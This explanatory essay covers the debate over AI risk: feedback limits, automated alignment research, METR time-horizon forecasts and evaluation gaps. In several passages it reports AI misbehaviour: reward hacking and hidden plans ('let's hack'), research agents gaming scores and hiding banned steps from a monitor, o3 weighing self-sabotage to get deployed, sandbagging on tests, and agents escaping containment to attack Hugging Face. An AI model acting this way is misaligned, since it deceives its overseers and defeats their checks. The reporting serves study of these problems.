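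When a question is hard, human approval can be a less reliable sign that an AI's answer is good. An article in TIME gave the hypothetical example of a chief executive who asks GPT-4 how to maximise her company's profits. She could probably tell if the advice would bankrupt the company. A far more capable system might give her a plan too complex for her to evaluate, and her approval would then be weak evidence that the plan was good.

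A calculation with invented numbers shows how feedback can start to reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a system can either attempt a task honestly or hand in flawed work that looks finished. An honest attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and raters approve it only if it succeeds. Raters catch flawed work with probability *d*, so they approve it with probability 1 − *d*. Training favours faking when

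1 − *d* > *p*

If an AI system's honest attempts at a task succeed 70% of the time and raters catch 90% of flawed work, faking earns approval only 10% of the time, so training favors honesty. If raters catch only 20%, faking earns approval 80% of the time, and training will teach the system to fake even if it has no hostile goal. Raters need to catch more than 30% of flawed work for honesty to earn approval more often than faking. On a harder task, where honest attempts succeed only 30% of the time, they need to catch more than 70%. Harder tasks therefore require raters to catch a larger share of flawed work, while also making the flaws more difficult to spot.

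Something similar has already happened in programming, with automated tests instead of human raters. The 2025 Singapore Consensus describes an AI system that found weaknesses in how its work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them.

The argument does not apply to every task, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. No human can beat the best chess programs, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won, and a computer can check a formal proof that no mathematician could have written. Feedback fails only on work that neither people nor machines can check reliably. Alignment researchers call many of these jobs "fuzzy tasks". Examples include judging whether a complicated plan is safe and doing parts of alignment research itself. Leike reports that Anthropic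 made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, even though its oversight research focused on them for much of the year.

### Remedies and what they have yet to show

Researchers have proposed several ways around the limits of human judgment. In AI-assisted oversight, AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, for example by debating each other in front of a human judge. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that this may not scale to superhuman systems and that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI overseers. Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings for signs of deception or malice, so that people need not rely on what the model tells them. Some developers already use it to supplement their tests, but researchers have yet to show that it is broadly better than simpler methods. Other researchers study generalization, or whether good behaviour on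 tasks that people can check carries over to tasks they can't. They have yet to show that they can predict this reliably.

No broadly superhuman system exists to test these methods on, so researchers often use stand-ins, such as a weak model supervising a stronger one. These experiments are useful, but the researchers usually know the right answers and can see afterwards where the supervision failed. People overseeing a superhuman system would not have that advantage. The 2026 Singapore Consensus adds that a method for overseeing smarter systems does not automatically improve safety, since developers could use it to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor.

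Some of the most optimistic people in the field accept that no method has yet passed this test. Leike is more hopeful about alignment than ever, but he still calls aligning systems whose actions people can no longer understand "an unsolved problem". The joint text by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams also treats alignment as unsolved. According to an AI-generated summary of comments from Saeri and colleagues' panel, several experts doubted that current measures would be enough against an AI pursuing its own goals, and one wrote that "we have no unified theory" of how such goals emerge.

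Statements from AI companies need some caution. According to SMARTmania, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers of Palisade Research's interviews to be suspicious because a lab pays her salary. Alignment researchers also have a reason to present their work as unfinished. But a company gains little in reputation by saying it does not know how to control its future products.

### Can AI do the alignment research?

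Leike's plan for aligning superhuman systems is to build an AI system that is as good as humans at alignment research, make sure people can trust it, and let it work out how to align its successors. Human researchers could still check this first system's work, because it would be in their own field.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of the idea at Anthropic. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known failures in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received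 a score, shared the result with the other agents and tried again. The rules forbade agents to train on the test questions or on answers from a stronger model.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that behaved well in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards would have closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of three to five benchmarks for each failure, so a method that left any one unimproved scored zero overall. They excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

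For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark that the agents had never optimised for. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the improvement did not generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark, so the method depends on having several good tests for each failure.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The people had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For three of the failures, no human idea that passed the check on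 general abilities scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. The comparison is better evidence that agents can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour against the $150 paid to each person, than that they have better judgment. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

Another experiment came closer to the situation Leike has in mind, in which a weaker system helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable by a common index (158 points against 156). After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But two points is a small gap in ability, and people could still understand what both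 models were doing.

Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. Some built training data that imitated the benchmarks, and others tried to hide a banned step from the monitor. The reported results include none of these attempts. The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases and might miss tricks devised by another copy of itself.

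The study is limited as evidence about superhuman AI mainly because every failure in it already had a test. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that people find hard to supervise. A new or rare failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. Some failures may also appear only after a system has worked for days, which would slow experiments and could let capabilities advance faster than alignment.

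Flawed alignment research could also look convincing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways for automated alignment research to go wrong. A misaligned AI researcher could sabotage the work. The human and AI researchers could fail to find a solution and know it. Or they could produce convincing results with errors that none of them noticed. Undetected errors are worse than a known failure, because developers would go ahead, wrongly believing that the next system was safe.

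A commenter on Leike's essay gave a reason to expect such errors. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, but thousands of copies of one model may share the same blind spot. Leike suggests asking models to replicate their most interesting results many times, which would remove random errors but not shared ones. Using models from several companies might help, unless the companies had trained them on much the same data in much the same way.

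For these reasons, the study is much stronger evidence against the claim that developers cannot fix today's systems than against the claim that nobody can align superhuman ones. It does make it more plausible that AI systems could partly solve the problem by taking over the measurable work, which would leave people more time for the rest.

### Whether a solution will come in time

Leike thinks that alignment "increasingly looks solvable" but does not assume that anyone will solve it soon enough. AI capabilities may improve much faster as AI systems take over more AI research, which would leave little time to learn how to align a superintelligence. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team that OpenAI set up in July 2023, under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. In January 2026, with that mid-2027 deadline about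 a year and a half away, Leike, by then at Anthropic, still described the central problem as unsolved.

People who expect superhuman AI soon tend to find the schedule more alarming. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to build systems that they cannot fully control or comprehend, the Los Angeles Times reported. Christiano's warning also concerned the very near term. AI Impacts' respondents in December 2024 gave much later dates. They gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Their date for automating every occupation was 2098.

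The risk also depends on how people use the time available. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has written that governments and companies could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, which is still large, if they coordinated internationally and invested heavily in safety.

Those who expect ordinary engineering to suffice can cite Leike's account of 2025, in which developers found misbehaviour, fixed much of it with simple changes to training, and released better models within months. If AI systems keep improving gradually, developers can adjust their methods with each generation. This is a good argument as long as failures show up before they do serious damage. It is weaker for failures that people cannot see, which the concerned camp expects from superhuman systems. The main question is therefore whether people will still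 be able to see misalignment as systems become more capable.

Others would put more effort into safeguards that work even when a system is misaligned. Khlaaf's comparison with nuclear facilities, which operators isolate and build to strict standards, is one such argument. Researchers in AI control design ways for people and weaker, more trusted AI systems to monitor a stronger system that might be working against them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also gave more prominence to society's ability to withstand failures than the 2025 edition did. It noted that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, but had too little incentive to use them. On this view, alignment research may well be unfinished, but other problems are more urgent. The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to both sides, since better isolation might have stopped the agents, but they escaped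 an environment meant to contain them.

LeCun disputes the problem's importance more directly. In a 2023 post cited by *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), he called its magnitude "ridiculously overblown" and said that people widely underestimate their ability to solve it. He also expects human-level AI to need a different architecture from today's language models. If he is right, both the misbehaviour of current models and the recent success in correcting it would be poor evidence about human-level systems, and developers would have to show afresh that they could align them.

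## Agreement that capabilities are advancing quickly, and the dispute over where the trend leads

Both sides of the argument about catastrophe largely agree that AI is improving fast, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to solve alignment. Mother Jones reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI systems would speed up their own development until they far surpassed people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam finds AI's capabilities impressive but argues that such forecasts greatly overestimate what it can do in real work. Much of their dispute is about a METR graph that plots the length of the tasks AI systems can complete against the systems' release dates.

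### How METR measures progress

Scores on ordinary tests are a poor guide to long-term progress. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, AI systems soon master each test, and researchers then write a harder one whose scores they cannot compare with the old ones. METR gets around this by using human working time as a common scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

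1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

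The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works. An agent with a two-hour horizon is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated that the best public models of early 2026 had a 50% chance of completing a task of about 12 hours and an 80% chance of completing one of about 1.5 hours. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope, *b*, of about two-thirds. It gives such a model an 84% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 96-hour task.

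The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore have helped with only some of its failures.

### What the measurements show

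According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. It rose to four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

Estimates of the doubling time differ because they cover different periods and tasks. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted a possible acceleration to every four months in 2024. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 109 days on the older set. In one year, the time horizon would grow about threefold with a seven-month doubling time, eightfold with four months, and seventeenfold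 with 89 days.

The value for any one model is much less certain. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. Lee reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate the limit of its abilities. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

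The doubling time is less sensitive to error than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Systematic errors in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If METR overestimates every task's length by the same factor, all the models' horizons rise together and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that affected only the hard tasks would change the rate. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, their quick times would make those tasks look too short and so understate recent progress. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

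In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

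A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into one number, so the scale remains useful after models master the easier tests. Epoch puts frontier progress at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). As a rule of thumb, Naam equates about five points on the index with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The horizon would then double every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's.

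These results fit METR's well but do not independently confirm them. The five-point rule comes from models that METR had already measured, and both measures depend mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. If AI systems improve faster on such tasks than on others, both measures will overstate general progress.

### From twelve hours to a month

METR's Megan Kinniment counts a month of human work as 167 hours, as 張 (2025), in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*, reports. Starting from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026, the number of doublings needed to reach a month is

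log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

At four months per doubling, this takes about 15 months, until May 2027. At seven months per doubling, it takes almost 27 months, until April 2028. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of the confidence interval and for the 80% horizon.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (50% success) | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
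| 5 hours (low end of the interval) | 5.1 | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| 66 hours (high end of the interval) | 1.3 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| 1.5 hours (80% success) | 6.8 | May 2028 | January 2030 |

Requiring 80% success adds three doublings, which take a year on the fast trend and 21 months on the slow one. This matters about as much as the choice between the two doubling times. The wide uncertainty about the starting point matters less than it might seem, because on an exponential trend even a large error causes a delay of only months.

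The result for GPT-6 Astra allows a rough check of the two trends. The model came out seven months after Claude Opus 4.6, by which time the horizon should have been about 40 hours on the four-month trend and 24 hours on the seven-month trend. A working week is 40 hours, so the result favours the faster trend. However, METR used different tasks for the two models, and one result cannot establish which trend is right.

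Every date in the table also assumes that the trend continues. METR reports that an exponential curve fits the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line, and that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, so a good fit to past data is little help in predicting when the levelling off might begin.

### Test scores and real work

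People who rely on an AI system may need it to succeed far more often than 50% or even 80% of the time. The curve for early 2026 implies a 99% horizon of only about 44 seconds. METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure 99% reliability, so that figure should not be taken literally, but it does show how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. How much this matters depends on how easily the work can be checked and redone. A programmer with a good automatic test can discard a failed attempt and try again, but a hospital cannot treat a patient twice and keep the better result.

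METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. They come with full instructions and a clear criterion for success, and the people METR times have no prior knowledge of the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, and says an experienced employee might need much less time. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

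Work that requires judgment showed the largest gap in the November update. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are fuzzy, and reinforcement learning improves models less easily on fuzzy tasks than on coding and mathematics. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results did not surprise him.

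AI companies may also have trained their models on the kinds of tasks METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an important part of the graph once rested on only 14 tasks, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning, areas where developers were already trying to improve their models. One or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. METR's reviewers also found that, on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate, Metavert reports.

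Data from inside AI companies avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. So in October the agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of two or three hours, while METR's tests suggest that agents can do so on tasks that take a working week. Success rates varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

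Naam uses the companies' data to estimate an 80% horizon for real research of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Predictions from test scores were 33 and 41 times as long. If AI systems improved as quickly in real work as on tests, a 33-fold gap would be five doublings, or a 20-month delay if the horizon doubles every four months. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon would then reach a month of work in November 2029 at that rate, or in March 2032 if it doubles every seven months.

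Naam expects an even longer delay, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. But OpenAI's figures show faster growth at lower success rates. In both March and October, doubling the length of a task cut the success rate by 10 or 11 percentage points. The success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose 23 points over those seven months, which is equivalent to about two doublings, or one every three to four months. That is close to METR's trend. The agents seem to have improved more on long tasks they used to fail than in reliability on short ones. This comparison is rough, because OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved.

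The sceptics have good evidence that tests overstate what AI systems can do at work today. Their evidence that real abilities are growing slowly is weaker and depends on the success rate they choose.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

The shortest forecasts assume that progress will accelerate because AI systems take over AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this has begun. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on the company's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

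METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use but called this number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that estimate is right, AI raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, and other causes added the remaining 0.2. That is far less than the twelvefold speedup that some Anthropic employees reported in informal polls. METR gave those polls little weight because people answered quickly and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company as much.

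The result surprised some well-informed people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR told readers that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

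However, outsiders cannot check most of the case, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

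The acceleration has other explanations. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Both findings could be right, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. The modest difference between Epoch's 14 points a year and OpenAI's 16.4 suggests that a doubling at one company need not mean a doubling across the industry.

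Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, progress need not keep accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two predictions that people often merge. The first is that AI will soon automate AI research, and the second is that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. The second depends on a loop in which better models do more research work, which increases the total research effort, which in turn produces better models. This loop must be strong enough to sustain itself even when the supply of computing power stays fixed.

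A simple model with invented numbers shows why the strength of the loop matters. Suppose that people improve a model by 10 points, that the better model's help leads to a further gain of *r* × 10 points, that this gain leads to another of *r*² × 10, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the gains shrink and their total is

10 / (1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.5 the total is 20 points, and with *r* = 0.8 it is 50. Both are real accelerations, but the gains shrink until they run out. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains do not shrink, and progress continues until something else stops it. A company could see its pace double in either case.

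Davidson thinks METR's report greatly strengthens the case for the first link. The second link is more doubtful, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power is evidence against economists who expected such a shortage to prevent any large gain. But the shortage may come later, and the value of some methods may become clear only in larger training runs, which AI researchers cannot replace with reasoning. Davidson therefore changed his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately, and considers one far from inevitable.

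METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study and it has little confidence in the conclusion. Over a longer period, progress could be limited by power plants and chip factories, which take years to build even if software improves quickly. Some recent gains may also be hard to repeat. Developers have moved a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, and once reinforcement learning takes up most of their computing budget, they can expand it only as fast as that budget grows.

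A smaller experiment suggests how much people still contribute. METR tested how far AI agents could improve a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model fastest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors put in roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. At best, the agents were cheaper than people only for budgets of up to $3,300, and the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, increased the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable but that many were unoriginal. Those models are older than GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's researchers credit people with most of the main ideas behind Astra too.

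### What the forecasts are about

Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. AI Impacts' latest dates are 2042 for machines that do every task better than people and 2098 for the automation of every occupation, compared with 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 survey. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the two dates are far apart because full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology.

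That explanation is doubtful, because respondents in both cases were told to consider whether automation was feasible and to ignore adoption. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 56-year gap more likely arises because people answer differently when they picture a whole job. Sarma and colleagues note that changes in wording can move the dates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

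Still, experts' forecasts have moved earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that do every task better than humans moved 13 years earlier, and by December 2024 it had moved another five. Sarma and colleagues find the same shift in prediction markets and in models based on computing power, which now centre on the 2030s. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts remain more cautious than the heads of AI companies. Better definitions would not remove the whole disagreement, because people with similar training who work in the same organisations and see the same data still reach very different conclusions.

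Researchers can accept that progress is fast and still doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This is the best-known evidence for a position like LeCun's, but it predates the models of late 2025 and 2026. It is also unclear how many respondents would count the recent growth of reinforcement learning as scaling up a current approach.

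Others accept that capable systems may arrive soon but expect them to change society slowly. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that companies may not trust an AI agent with important work even when it performs well on tests. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which factories took decades to reorganise around. Slow adoption would give workers and governments time to adapt, but it offers less protection against a dangerous system inside the company that built it. Such a system can do harm without any customer adopting it, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

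## Agreement that understanding and evaluation lag deployment

AI companies release systems before anyone can explain how they produce their answers or reliably predict how they will behave outside tests. Many people on both sides of the dispute over catastrophe agree on this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI guided by more than 100 experts, gives the fullest account of the evidence. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. Meanwhile, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

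Explaining a model's behaviour is hard because developers do not write its rules. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numerical parameters, and what the model learns is spread across them, so researchers often cannot trace an answer to its cause. Asking the model to explain its decisions is little help because its explanations tend to be misleading, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

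This would matter less if tests could predict what the systems will do. Doctors could see aspirin's effects on patients, so they prescribed it for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it worked. AI developers also have to rely on observed behaviour, but it supports much weaker conclusions. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to show that a system meets a numerical reliability standard. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet offer similar assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

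### From a test to a safety claim

Suppose a company wants to show that its new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. An evaluation supports this claim in four steps:

1. Evaluators choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability, such as questions about laboratory work.
2. They elicit the ability by giving the model the instructions, tools and computing time it needs to do its best.
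3. They score the results.
4. They infer from the scores what would happen if real people used the model.

The choice of tasks can go wrong because the model has already seen them. AI companies train models on vast amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers of published tests. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the answers and can solve a share *a* of unfamiliar problems, its expected score is

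score = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

A model that can solve 60% of unfamiliar problems and has memorised a quarter of the test will score about 70%. Most developers do not track or disclose this contamination, and outsiders can rarely check because companies keep their training data secret.

Some tasks are also poor measures of the ability they are meant to test. On a multiple-choice test, a model may find the right answer through a shortcut that would be useless in a laboratory. Testing a dangerous ability directly may require the model to do something dangerous, so evaluators have a reason to use safer substitutes. Even good tasks do not stay useful for long. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best models reach the top of the scale. They recommend tests with new questions every month and others that evaluators keep secret.

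A model's test results depend partly on elicitation, meaning how evaluators try to draw out its abilities. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model did substantially better on mathematics and science questions when it had more computing time for each answer. A low score may therefore mean only that the evaluators did not try hard enough. Even repeated failures don't prove that a model can't do a task, since someone with better tools or more patience might succeed. Red-teaming, in which people act as attackers to find weaknesses, has the same limitation. Researchers have bypassed some models' safeguards just by rephrasing a harmful request, so a red team that never tried the right phrasing would have reported that the safeguards worked.

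Scores become unreliable when a model finds a way to pass without doing the task, as happened on some of METR's longest tasks, or behaves differently because it recognises the test. "Recognises" here means only that the model's output refers to the test or changes because of it. Bengio and colleagues do not claim that models are conscious. In one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model had information that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities. Its written reasoning included the question "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" In several experiments, models scored lower when they had information that high scores would restrict their use.

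Evaluators try to catch such behaviour by monitoring what a model writes while it works. This helps less if training has taught the model to hide its plans, as it did with the system that wrote "let's hack". Bengio and colleagues say that reliable testing before release is harder than it was a year earlier, because more models now distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes. Apollo Research later ran into this problem with Claude 4.6.

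### From test scores to real use

A perfect score on a perfect test would still leave a large uncertainty about rare failures. Suppose evaluators draw *n* requests at random from real use and the model handles all of them safely. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest failure rate compatible with this result is roughly

*p* = 3 / *n*

After a model gives 1,000 safe answers in testing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If 700 million people each made one such request a week, that rate would produce about 2.1 million failures weekly. To be confident of no more than one failure a week on average, evaluators would need about 2.1 billion tests without a failure.

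The tests used in practice are also not random samples of real use. In one study, adjusting language models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but hardly changed their benchmark scores. Another study, of more than 300,000 real medical conversations, found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results.

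Tests can exaggerate a system's usefulness as well as its safety. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI assistance slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed it had made them faster. In another study, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed a lot of human effort before anyone could use it in a real project. Both studies used systems from before 2026, and newer ones may do better, but the results still show that benchmark scores and users' impressions can't replace measurements in the workplace.

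According to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), members of an international network of government evaluators agree that they should test whole AI systems and not just the models inside them, but they have not settled how. A model with access to the internet, a company's files and a payment system can do things that the model alone cannot, and every combination of tools may need its own test.

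### How the international report records agreement and dissent

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to an official statement of what AI experts agree on. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for it, and the UK appointed Yoshua Bengio as Chair. A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists review early drafts. The team then sends a combined draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers adopt the comments they consider appropriate. They make no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025, so it predates the attack on Hugging Face.

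People from both camps took part. Kapoor was in the writing group, and Narayanan, Hinton and Stuart Russell were senior advisers. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, was an informal reviewer. Bengio and colleagues say the contributors differ on how quickly AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether safeguards will prove adequate. They report much more agreement on the core findings, including that current methods of managing the risks are improving but insufficient.

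The report carries a disclaimer, however, that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, or even of the Chair.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedures for the first report, including the rules for handling dissent. The Chair tries to reach consensus among the panel members nominated by governments, and makes the final decision if that fails. Members who still disagree with the near-final text may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's nominee used this option in the interim report of May 2024, objecting that its tone was too negative. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice still included the option when the government updated it in July 2025, during preparations for the second edition.

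The contents list of the 2026 edition includes no appendix of differing views. This is mild evidence that the panel broadly agreed, since its members were explicitly invited to object. It isn't evidence that Narayanan, Kapoor or the other contributing researchers agreed, because only panel members had the right to record a dissent.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence makes a looser claim. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) presents the findings as a broad consensus but does not require any member to endorse every point. This makes it easier to publish a common text, but readers cannot tell whether a particular sentence had the support of everyone or of a bare majority.

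### Why the two camps draw opposite lessons

The joint text in Asterisk is better evidence that opponents accept the evaluation gap. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team agree that AI systems are less useful in practice than their benchmark scores suggest, and that evaluations often miss misalignment. They disagree about how large the gap between scores and usefulness is. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI systems could outscore the best humans on a programming benchmark and still be unable to replace programmers. The *AI 2027* team treats some benchmarks, especially those based on AI research, as important evidence of how soon AI could automate that research.

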